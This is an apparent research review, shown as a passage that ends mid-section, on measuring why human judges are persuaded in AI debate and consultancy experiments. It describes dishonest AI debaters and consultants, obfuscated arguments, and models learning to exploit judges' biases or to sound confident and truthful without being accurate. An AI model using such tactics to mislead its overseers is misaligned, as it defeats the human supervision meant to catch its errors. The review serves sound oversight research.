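# Measuring whether human judges are persuaded by AI debaters' arguments

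## What it means for a judge to be persuaded for good reasons

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot reliably answer alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which answer is right. Developers can then train the systems by rewarding the winner of each debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) because they were concerned that asking people to rate a system's answers stops working once the raters cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

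A judge can reach a correct verdict by following the arguments, but also by trusting the side that sounded more confident, already holding the right opinion, or guessing. These reasons differ considerably in how well they predict whether the judge will be right on the next question, particularly one where nobody can look up the answer. Researchers have therefore tried to measure why judges reach their verdicts as well as how often they are right.

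### The debate game and its comparison conditions

A debate runs as follows.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater takes an answer to defend. In the game of Irving and colleagues the debaters choose for themselves and may even choose the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the answers, one correct and one incorrect, so that they know which side is honest.
3. The debaters make short statements, in turn or simultaneously, up to a fixed limit.
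4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses. In training, this reward makes the winning kind of argument more likely next time.

After training, nobody needs to run the debate. The system simply gives its answer, shaped by whatever past verdicts rewarded.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran a version with people in every role. Of their 19 participants, 12 came from New York University's debate team. The questions were about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Debaters had 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotations from the story. The judge gave a probability for each answer before seeing any arguments, revised it after every round, and decided when to stop. Her score was $\log_2 p - 0.05t$, where $p$ is the final probability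 she gave the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who ended at 80% on the correct answer after three extra rounds would score about −0.47, while one who stopped immediately at 50% would score −1. Over many debates, a judge does best under this rule by reporting the probabilities she believes.

The method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. Their theoretical argument replaces the judge with a fast program $H$, which takes the question $q$ and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. In a two-move debate, the first debater wins if there is a statement $x$ for which $H(q,x,y)$ is true for every reply $y$. Longer debates let the same $H$ settle much harder questions, up to the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. But $H$ can settle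 these harder questions only by using the debaters' statements. If its verdict doesn't depend on them, $H(q,x,y)$ reduces to $H(q)$, the verdict the judge would have given without a debate.

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate and designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training models on people's ratings. A single adviser argues for one answer, which has a 50% chance of being correct, and the judge questions the adviser before deciding. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) gave that name to the version in which the adviser argues for the answer it would itself give.

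A coin flip decides which answer a consultant defends, so the judge learns nothing from the choice of answer alone. An open consultant chooses its own answer, so how far the judge should trust that choice depends on how reliable the consultant is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) likens consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, but that situation is closer to open consultancy because the model picked the answer.

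### Five routes to one verdict

Suppose a county official has to decide whether a 34-tonne lorry can cross an old bridge. Debater A says yes: the bridge has a rating of 40 tonnes. Debater B says no: the rating assumed four sound girders at 10 tonnes each, and page 12 of last year's inspection report says that one has rusted through, which leaves 30. The official picks "no", and "no" is correct. She could have arrived there in any of five ways:

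- Evaluating the argument. She sees that three girders carry 30 tonnes, that 30 is less than 34, and that A never disputed the rust.
- Deferring to a source. She knows that the model behind both debaters says "no" when someone asks it directly, and that settles it for her.
- Keeping a prior belief. She has distrusted that bridge for years and would have said no before reading a word.
- Following a surface cue. B's speech has page numbers and engineering terms in it, and A's does not.
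- Guessing. She lost the thread, the form required an answer, and she clicked one.

B gets the same reward each time. Real judges presumably mix these ways of deciding, and a study's design can make some of them easier or harder. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Michael and colleagues largely prevented this by using fiction, about which judges had no opinions. In 91% of their debates, the judge's initial confidence was between 45% and 55%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) instead recruited judges for their existing views on COVID-19, mainstream or sceptical, to study prior belief.

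Some surface cues track the truth, so a judge can reach the right verdict without assessing the arguments. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn about "tells", such as the extra time a human liar needs to construct a plausible story. Michael and colleagues noticed that their dishonest debaters often took longer, so they showed the judge neither speech until both were in. Without that precaution, a judge might have scored well by timing the debaters, but her score would not have shown how well she could judge AI debaters, which have no reason to hesitate in the same way. Other cues are unrelated to the truth, and experiments have found that rhetoric alone can shift verdicts.

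### A counterfactual definition

The official who did the sum would have acted differently from the other four if the debate had gone differently. We can therefore say that a judge accepts an answer because of the argument if her verdict would change were the argument relevantly flawed, and would stay the same if only the argument's source or style changed.

If page 12 of the bridge report had described rust on a handrail instead of the girder, and A had pointed this out after B made the same speech, the official who did the sum would say yes. The one who distrusts the bridge, the one who defers to the model's known answer and the one who likes page numbers would still say no, and the guesser would be as likely to say no as before. If the rust were on the girder but B used no jargon, the official who relied on the jargon would lose her reason for siding with B. The official who defers to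 the model would switch to yes if told that its own answer was "yes". The definition needs both of its conditions because a judge with a fixed prior never changes her answer, and so passes the test for source and style.

One complication is the word "relevantly", since a misprinted page number should not change the verdict. Some serious flaws are also too well hidden for anybody to catch. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) discusses obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate. No judge could respond to such a flaw, so it makes more sense to ask which flaws a judge responds to than whether she responds to flaws in general.

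Whether a judge is persuaded for good reasons also depends on who has to find the flaw in an argument. In a debate, the opponent is supposed to point it out, so the judge only has to recognise it. In consultancy, she has to find it herself by questioning the consultant. The same judge could therefore accept an answer on the strength of the argument in one setting and fail to do so in the other.

A judge may have two reasons for her verdict. An official who both distrusts the bridge and follows the sum says no whichever version of page 12 she reads, but she ought to be less sure after reading the handrail version. Researchers could detect that difference from her stated probability but not from her verdict. They can't directly observe how a single judge would have responded to the other version, because someone who has read one version of a debate cannot come to the other fresh. They have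 to compare groups of judges, or look for indirect signs in what a judge reads, says and remembers.

### Whom a judge can defer to in a debate

In consultancy, a deferential judge can follow the consultant. For debate, Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters, which keeps them evenly matched and means that trusting the model favours neither side.

The judge might follow whichever copy sounds more confident or fluent, taking that manner as a sign of knowledge. In this case, deference overlaps with the influence of surface cues. Whether the judge reads confidence as evidence of knowledge or merely likes it hardly matters for training, because a debater can learn to sound confident in either case.

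The judge might also side with the copy that argues for the model's own answer, if she knows which copy that is. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied a format called open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer the model gives when asked directly. Their judges, themselves language models, were not told which debater was the protagonist, because the researchers identified the protagonists afterwards, in transcripts of ordinary debates. A person who had asked a chatbot the question before watching it debate itself would know which copy was defending the chatbot's original answer.

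### Whether deference is a mistake

A judge who insists on thinking for herself may well be less accurate than one who simply defers to the model. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, so the odds that its answer is right are 9 to 1 before the judge reads anything. If she then notices what looks like a flaw, she should overrule the model only if an apparent flaw like that is more than nine times as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. A layperson reading about structural engineering or gene expression can rarely claim that, because sound arguments on unfamiliar subjects can look odd for many reasons. The manner in which an argument is presented can also be informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes on the *Cognitive Science* page of its research agenda that non-experts can judge experts' trustworthiness from features such as tone, confidence and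 crispness, though it leaves open whether similar signals exist for AI models. Simple deference is therefore a useful benchmark for judges' accuracy.

But the judge needs evidence for the 90% figure. When she is overseeing a model, she is testing its reliability, so she cannot assume that reliability in order to pass the model. If she always agrees with the model, right and wrong answers earn the same reward, and training cannot favor the right ones. Kenton and colleagues saw something close to this with their model judges, which an open consultant convinced about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. They conclude that training on such verdicts risks amplifying the consultant's errors.

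The 90% figure also does not stay fixed. A track record comes from questions that people could check, and from the model as it was before the next round of training. If confidence wins debates, training will make the model more confident, and its confidence will no longer track its knowledge as it did before. Michael and colleagues similarly argue that human raters who cannot tell true outputs from false ones train models to sound truthful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends this point to AI systems doing safety research, where many tasks have no clear test of success and a human reviewer's approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

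The reply seems right about oversight, but it does not show that the official is irrational to defer to the model. She should probably defer if she needs the best available answer soon and the model has a long, relevant record, but not if her verdict will be used to train or audit the model.

A judge can be persuaded for good reasons and still take some claims on trust. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Both debaters accept three statements about "functors" and "adjoints", but one of them denies a fourth. The judge cannot assess the three statements, but she can see that the fourth follows from them. She trusts the three only because neither debater objects to them, which is different from believing whoever sounds confident. It is unclear whether people can do this reliably, and Irving and colleagues ask whether a debater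 could slip in a step that looks logical but is not.

### Why researchers want to measure this

Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying a judge's strengths or weaknesses. It makes a judge stronger if she can follow arguments she could not have invented and will drop a bias once somebody exposes it. If the judge is weak, a debater's best strategy may be to exploit her weaknesses. They suspect that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability, but they call this only an intuition and say that nobody knows whether people are above it. They also leave open whether skill at judging carries over from one field to another. It needs to, because developers want to use debate for questions that have no independent source of truth.

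Buhl and colleagues address the same worry in their sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The system is a hypothetical AI research agent trained through debate, and one of the sketch's claims is that the human judgements used in training have bounded systematic error. Random errors, they argue, should cancel out over training. On that reasoning, guessing is the least harmful of the bad routes to a verdict, since it mostly adds noise. Shared prior beliefs, surface cues and deference to a confident manner push many verdicts in the same direction, and debaters can learn to exploit them during training. The sketch also has a model imitate the human judges, so the judges' habits would affect the model's verdicts too.

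As evidence for the claim, Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates in fields like mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. They doubt that success there would necessarily generalise to questions nobody can verify, and they do not know how much error is acceptable. They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. Whether success generalises depends partly on how judges reach their verdicts. Accuracy in mathematics may carry over to other subjects if it came from checking steps, but is much less likely to if it came from a quirk of the debaters' style.

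AISI's agenda proposes experiments on these worries, testing whether people with AI assistance tend to ignore it or follow it slavishly, and whether they could tell which of two copies of a strong model was correct if one tried to find flaws in the other's argument. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, the Institute's 2026 paper on human supervision, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and supervisors' inability to verify work beyond their own expertise. They think the psychology of these judgements has been studied far too little, given how much of AI training depends on them.

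Irving and Askell once staged an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, with a layperson present, and the layperson picked the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't realize this and so never corrected it. The verdict alone would wrongly suggest that the lie had been persuasive. For their second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout.

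## Verdict accuracy compared with simple deference

The simplest way to test judges is to ask them questions whose answers the researchers already know and count how often they answer correctly. A score of 84% would be impressive if the judge could otherwise only have guessed, but poor if her adviser is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore compare a judge's score with what she would have scored by a simpler method, such as relying on her own knowledge or always agreeing with the adviser.

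### Accuracy in three studies

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 established the usual comparisons. The models that debated in them are now several generations old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest as estimates of how well debate works.

Michael and colleagues took their questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset about long texts. They kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader got right with unlimited time. When humans argued, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 argued, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, too small a difference to tell which format was better. The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer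 key. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team started collecting debates in February 2023, added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, and the mix of participants changed over that time.

Language models wrote all the arguments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions and a second model call picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and a 900-word limit, so neither format gave the judge more to read. In the final test, 21 people made 953 judgements on 47 QuALITY questions. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Language models acting as judges scored 76%, 54% and 48% in the same three conditions.

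The human figure of 60% comes from a later run on 24 different questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. The researchers also selected the judges, starting with 30 and keeping those who agreed most with their colleagues and gave the best explanations. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy, which surprised the researchers.

Kenton and colleagues used only model judges but tested them on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but it beat the judge model answering alone only in some cases. Debate helped when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, though giving the judge the article helped more. On text questions where the debaters had no extra information, one mid-strength judge did somewhat better with debate than alone, another showed no significant gain,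 and the weakest and strongest judges did worse.

Khan and colleagues also varied the debaters' skill. A model judge was more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive model debated each other, but less accurate when a consultant was more persuasive. This is encouraging for debate because training makes debaters more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker tendency in the same direction for debate, mainly on the reading tasks.

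Two of the teams examined their human judges' mistakes. Khan and colleagues found that in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, and in 25% the judge had misread something or missed key evidence. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of their wrong debate verdicts partly to judges giving too much weight to superficial behaviour. Neither team examined the correct verdicts, some of which may also have been due to superficial behaviour.

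### What each baseline rules out

Direct answering, where the judge sees no arguments, measures how accurate she is without help from the debate. If judges score 60% alone and 88% after a debate, prior belief and guessing cannot explain the difference, but the information they got from the debate might. In the QuALITY experiments, a judge could have read the debaters' verified quotations and skipped the arguments. Khan and colleagues tested this with a model judge and found that quotations alone produced higher accuracy than quotations and arguments together. Kenton and colleagues take this to suggest that the verified quotations contributed more to accuracy than the arguing did. Debate's advantage over direct answering also shrank on tasks where the debaters had nothing to quote, which is probably related.

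Consultancy controls for deference to the adviser. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, because a coin flip decides which side the consultant argues, so the people who scored 78% in Khan and colleagues' consultancies were not simply deferring. Comparing debate with consultancy shows what an opponent adds. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this is a low bar, because showing that judges do better with debate amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

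Consultancy is an especially easy baseline for debate to beat if the judge is gullible. According to Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the model judge in Khan and colleagues' study believed the consultant about 90% of the time. That explains its 54% accuracy with consultancy, and much of the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy for model judges, compared with 10 points for human judges. Michael adds that he and his colleagues later trained a better-calibrated judge and still found that stronger debaters made it more accurate.

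Judges can also score well in consultancy because the consultant lies badly. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. The researchers suggest that judges noticed GPT-4's clumsy lies but never quite lost their doubts when it was honest. Dishonest human consultants lied better and fooled judges 40% of the time.

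In open consultancy, the adviser picks its own answer, so a judge who always agrees is exactly as accurate as the adviser. This is the relevant baseline if the alternative to debate is simply believing the model. In Kenton and colleagues' study, a judge who always agreed would have scored 88% on the reading tasks, 84% on the other text tasks and 71% on questions with images.

One study compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one debater defends the model's own answer. On the reading tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with either. However, when the model had picked the wrong answer, judges were far more likely to notice in a debate, but they also rejected more of its right answers. Since the model was usually right, those extra rejections lowered the overall score enough to hide the improvement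 in catching wrong answers, which matters a great deal for oversight.

### The deference benchmark

A judge can even beat her adviser without assessing anything it says. Suppose she knows the answers to 40% of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest. She gets half her guesses right, so she scores 70%. Her adviser scores 75%. If she answers the questions she knows and accepts the adviser's answer to all the others, she scores

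$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.85.$$

Together, the judge and the adviser are 15 points more accurate than the judge alone and 10 points more accurate than the adviser alone. This gain doesn't require the adviser to give any arguments, and the judge hasn't evaluated any.

In general, if she knows a share $k$ of the answers and the adviser has accuracy $a$, the pair scores $k + (1-k)a$, which beats the adviser by $k(1-a)$. This assumes that the adviser is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, which is optimistic because people and models often find the same questions easy. If the adviser instead gets 90% of the questions she knows and 65% of the rest, it still averages 75%, but the pair scores 79%. If the adviser gets everything right that she knows, she never corrects it and the pair scores 75%, the same as the adviser alone.

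Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe this strategy and point out that it stops working as oversight once models become more capable. They suspect that it contributed to a well-known positive result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a chatbot answered hard questions better than either the chatbot or people on their own. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the chatbot had helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversation logs and think much simpler behaviour could explain some of the gain on the factual questions.

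Researchers can estimate the benchmark for their own study by having judges first answer every question alone. They then need the adviser's accuracy on the questions each judge was unsure about, since its overall accuracy may be misleading. If the judges score above this benchmark, something besides their own knowledge and deference must be helping them. In most debate experiments, researchers assign the sides and the judge does not know which answer the model prefers. The judge therefore has no adviser's answer to accept, so the benchmark is the judge's unaided score.

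### Judges who scored below the model

Recchia and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on questions that participants were unlikely to know. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, an extended version of the same paper, describes it more fully. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The adviser was GPT-3.5. The researchers had asked it every question in advance and arranged the sets so that it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew only that it was usually right.

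Each participant first answered alone and stated a probability. Half then read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which the researchers call a one-turn debate. Everyone could then question the model freely before giving a final answer. Participants spent about seven minutes on a typical question. The instructions recommended techniques that had seemed to help Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking for specific facts and testing each answer separately.

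On their own, participants got 55% right. After talking to the model they got 71%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying its original answers. Those who had not seen the paired arguments scored 69%, also significantly below the model, while those who had seen them scored 73%, which was not significantly below it. The planned test found no significant difference in improvement between the two groups, so these results are not evidence that debate closed the gap. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if their questioning technique proved useful to a model, but this made no detectable difference.

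Someone who knew a tenth of the answers and guessed the rest would score 55%. If they instead deferred on the rest to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would score 77.5%, which is the deference benchmark. These judges scored more than six points below it, evidently because they overruled the model in the wrong places. A larger follow-up experiment, in which people could research the questions online, also found no overall benefit from the extra assistance it tested.

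Participants did sometimes assess the model successfully, though. In 72 cases, which the accuracy figures all count the same way, a participant gave the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. The researchers read all 72 conversations and the participants' notes. In 40 cases, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. In 20, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant may just have believed it. The other 12 were mostly slips and cases where the participant learned nothing useful.

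### Separating discrimination from willingness to agree

In an exploratory analysis, participants who read the paired arguments were more accurate than the others on the questions that the model got wrong. The arguments may have helped them tell when the model was wrong, or made them more sceptical of it in general. There is some support for general scepticism, since participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer overall, and a planned test found no sign that the arguments had made them better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

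Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a separate number to each of these. Suppose that every answer leaves the judge with an impression of how convincing it is, which we can place on a number line. Impressions vary from question to question along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, correct answers lie a distance $d'$ above incorrect ones. If zero is the midpoint, the curve for correct answers is centred on $d'/2$ and the curve for incorrect answers on $-d'/2$. The judge accepts every answer that makes an impression above her threshold, $c$. If $H$ is the share of correct answers she accepts and $F$ is the share of incorrect ones, then

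$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Let $z$ be the inverse of $\Phi$, which turns a proportion back into a position on the line. Then $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(F) = -d'/2 - c$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $d'$, and adding them gives $c$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

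A higher $d'$ means the judge is better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A lower $c$ means she accepts answers more readily, whether or not they are correct.

Suppose judges accept 60% of a consultant's correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones. The developer then gives the consultant a warmer and more assured manner, and the judges now accept 80% of the correct answers and 64% of the incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, accuracy falls from 60% to 58% and $d'$ from 0.51 to 0.48, while $c$ falls from 0 to −0.60 because the judges have become much more willing to agree with the consultant. Someone who looked only at accuracy and $d'$ would conclude that the new manner had almost no effect.

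The same calculation is possible for some of the real experiments:

| Judges' situation | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, original manner | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Example, warmer manner | 80% | 64% | 0.48 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4 as consultant, 2023 | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| People as consultants, 2023 | about 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |
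| Questioning GPT-3.5 on law, medicine and Lojban | about 82% | about 62.5% | 0.60 | −0.62 |

The two rows for 2023 use Michael and colleagues' results. The 88% figure assumes that half the human consultants were honest, as the design intended. Judges were less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4, mostly because they were worse at telling honest consultants from dishonest ones. They were also rather willing to agree with human consultants, but slightly reluctant to agree with GPT-4.

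The last row uses Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment. Each participant saw one question that the model had answered incorrectly. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, so they accepted the model's error about 62.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of its right answers. These judges could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they scored lower than they would have by accepting every answer.

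Changing the judges' threshold for accepting an answer would hardly have helped. When an adviser is right three times out of four, the most accurate threshold for a judge with a $d'$ of 0.60 is about −1.8. She would then accept 98% of its correct answers and 94% of its incorrect ones, and be right just over 75% of the time. A judge who discriminates this weakly is most accurate when she agrees with nearly everything, which is useless for overseeing the model.

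A judge can have a high $d'$ without following the arguments if she already knew some of the answers or picked up on a cue that happens to correlate with the truth. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the 20 participants whose chatbot switched to the correct answer contributed to the $d'$ of 0.60, even if they simply believed it.

A judge who must choose between two debaters cannot accept both answers, so the threshold $c$ cannot measure a general willingness to agree. It can instead measure a preference for debater A's side if researchers let $H$ be how often she chooses A when A is right, and $F$ how often she chooses A when B is right. If $H$ is 80% and $F$ is 40%, $c$ is −0.29, and the negative value means she leans towards A.

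The meaning of that lean depends on how the researchers label the sides. If A is always the debater who speaks first, $c$ measures an effect of order. If A is always the debater defending the model's own answer, and the judge knows this, $c$ can indicate deference. Comparing $d'$ between debate and consultancy also requires care, because a judge who hears both sides has more information than one who hears a single consultant. The standard correction divides the debate $d'$ by $\sqrt{2}$, assuming that the two sides' arguments supply independent evidence.

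### Whether the verdicts reward honesty

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think accuracy is the wrong measure if the verdicts will be used to train a model. They illustrate this with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In a small test on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore produce very accurate verdicts, and could be more accurate than real oversight methods that use weak judges, even though it involves no oversight.

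Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares what a model would gain by arguing for the truth with what it would gain by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability that she gives the false answer after the model has argued for that one. These come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If a judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, then $\log p_\top - \log p_\bot$ is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, because the model does equally well whichever answer it argues for.

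The score difference can also fall substantially when $d'$ barely changes. If we treat the acceptance rates in the consultant example as the judges' probabilities, the score difference is 0.41 with the original manner and 0.22 with the warmer one. The judges discriminate about as well as before, but lying now earns almost as high a score as honesty, so training on their verdicts would push the consultant less strongly towards the truth.

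In a debate between identical models that speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater we call the agent. The two probabilities then add up to 1, and the score difference contains the same information as the judge's probability for the correct answer. The score difference is therefore mainly useful for comparing debate with formats that have a single adviser. It avoids the assumptions that random and open consultancy each make about how often that adviser would lie.

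Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested it on 100 school mathematics problems, with a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. They replaced the logarithms with a quadratic score with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke simultaneously. Rewarding a model for matching the answer the judge would have given unaided scored 1.24, and letting the judge read one argument for one side scored 1.23. Consultancy scored only 0.28 to 0.37. The judge was apparently easier to mislead when it could ask the consultant questions.

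Debate's lead over the unaided judge is modest, and the researchers describe the experiment as a small demonstration. A judge could also produce a high score difference by relying on a telltale sign of lying, if that sign was reliable in the experiment. The method depends on instructing a model to be honest in one run and dishonest in the other, and a model that lied without being told to might lie more skilfully. The researchers also warn that an average can hide rare disasters, such as a single piece of sabotaged code that gets past the judge, so they suggest looking at a protocol's worst score differences as well as the average.

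## Changes in belief, confidence and behaviour

A judge who gives the right answer after a debate may have believed it all along. If researchers also ask for her answer beforehand, they can see whether she changed her mind, in which direction and by how much. Psychologists have long studied advice-taking this way, by having a person answer a question, receive advice and answer again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about somebody from a profile, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, read an AI's prediction with its explanation, and then gave a final prediction and rating. They also had to identify the profile features the AI had highlighted, to check that they had read the advice.

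### Switches, log-odds and weight of advice

When a question has two possible answers, a judge can stay right, stay wrong, switch towards the truth or switch away from it. The change in a group's accuracy is the share who switch towards the truth minus the share who switch away. A gain of 5 points could mean that 5% of judges switched towards the truth and nobody else switched, or that 25% switched towards it and 20% away. The two cases have the same accuracy before the debate and the same accuracy after it, but in the second the debate misleads almost as many judges as it corrects.

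Switches miss any change that stops short of reversing the verdict, so some researchers ask for probabilities and measure the change in log-odds. If a judge gives an answer probability $p_0$ before the debate and $p_1$ after it, the change is

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the answer is right than if it is wrong. The change in log-odds is the logarithm of that ratio, so it measures how much weight the judge in effect gave the debate as evidence. A judge who goes from 50% to 80% has quadrupled her odds, a change of 1.39 in log-odds. One who goes from 80% to 94% has also quadrupled them, although her probability rose by only 14 points. Because 100% corresponds to infinite log-odds, Recchia and colleagues count any probability above 99% as 99%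 and any below 1% as 1%. Even so, people who type "100" when they mean "fairly sure" can have a large effect on the average.

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}.$$

Suppose a judge estimates that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes, an adviser says 80, and the judge revises her estimate to 60. She has moved 20 tonnes of the 40-tonne gap, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the adviser and 1 if she had adopted the adviser's figure, and it is undefined if they agreed to begin with. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who saw one recommendation from a company's AI gave it an average weight of 0.38. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*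 (2025), this weight is the only common reliance measure that extends from discrete choices to numerical estimates. It also depends on the judge's first estimate. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) points out that people tend to discount advice that is far from their own opinion, so the same adviser may seem more influential with one judge than with another.

Weight of advice is better suited to consultancy than to debate. When two debaters defend opposite answers, one in effect recommends a probability of 100% and the other 0%, so the formula has no single piece of advice to use. If the debaters defended different numbers, researchers could estimate a separate weight for each. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* did this for people who saw recommendations from two AIs. It found weights of 0.37 and 0.28 on the recommendations and 0.35 on the person's own first forecast.

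### Movement towards right and wrong advice

None of these measures shows why a judge's view changed. If the official with the old bridge goes from 50% to 80% sure that the lorry cannot cross, she may have done the calculation herself, deferred to the model or been impressed by the engineering terms. A shift towards the truth doesn't show the reason by itself either, because a judge who shifts towards whatever an adviser says will shift towards the truth whenever the adviser is right.

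Deference does predict how far she should move. Suppose she is undecided and learns that an adviser who is right 75% of the time favours "no". The adviser's record alone makes "no" three times as likely as "yes", so her log-odds should rise by ln 3, or about 1.10, before she has read any argument. They should rise by the same amount when the adviser happens to be wrong, since she has no way of knowing that. A judge who is following the arguments ought to move further when the adviser is right. The informative quantity is therefore a difference:

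$$D = (\text{average movement towards right advice}) - (\text{average movement towards wrong advice}).$$

A judge who only defers has a $D$ of zero, however much she changes her view. A positive $D$ is evidence of discrimination, the ability that $d'$ measures, but it does not show what the judge based that discrimination on.

For two-option questions, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures of appropriate reliance on AI. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, out of those where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and someone who never switches scores the reverse, so appropriate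 reliance requires a high score on both.

Researchers disagree about how to classify cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three schemes for classifying a person who starts with a wrong answer, hears the same wrong answer from the AI and sticks to it. The traditional scheme classifies this as over-reliance, the second as detrimental reliance, and the third leaves it unlabelled. The third seems the most sensible, since the person may not have relied on the AI at all. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) avoided the problem by showing people advice only when it contradicted their first answer, after a pilot in which ten students never changed an answer that the advice confirmed. These cases are still worth keeping in studies of persuasion, because they show how often people change their answers when nobody is urging them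 to.

Trust can also build up over the course of an experiment. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) examines how people judge an adviser when nobody tells them who was right. One way is to count how often the adviser agrees with them. If a judge is right with probability $j$ and an independent adviser with probability $a$, then on two-option questions they agree with probability

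$$ja + (1-j)(1-a).$$

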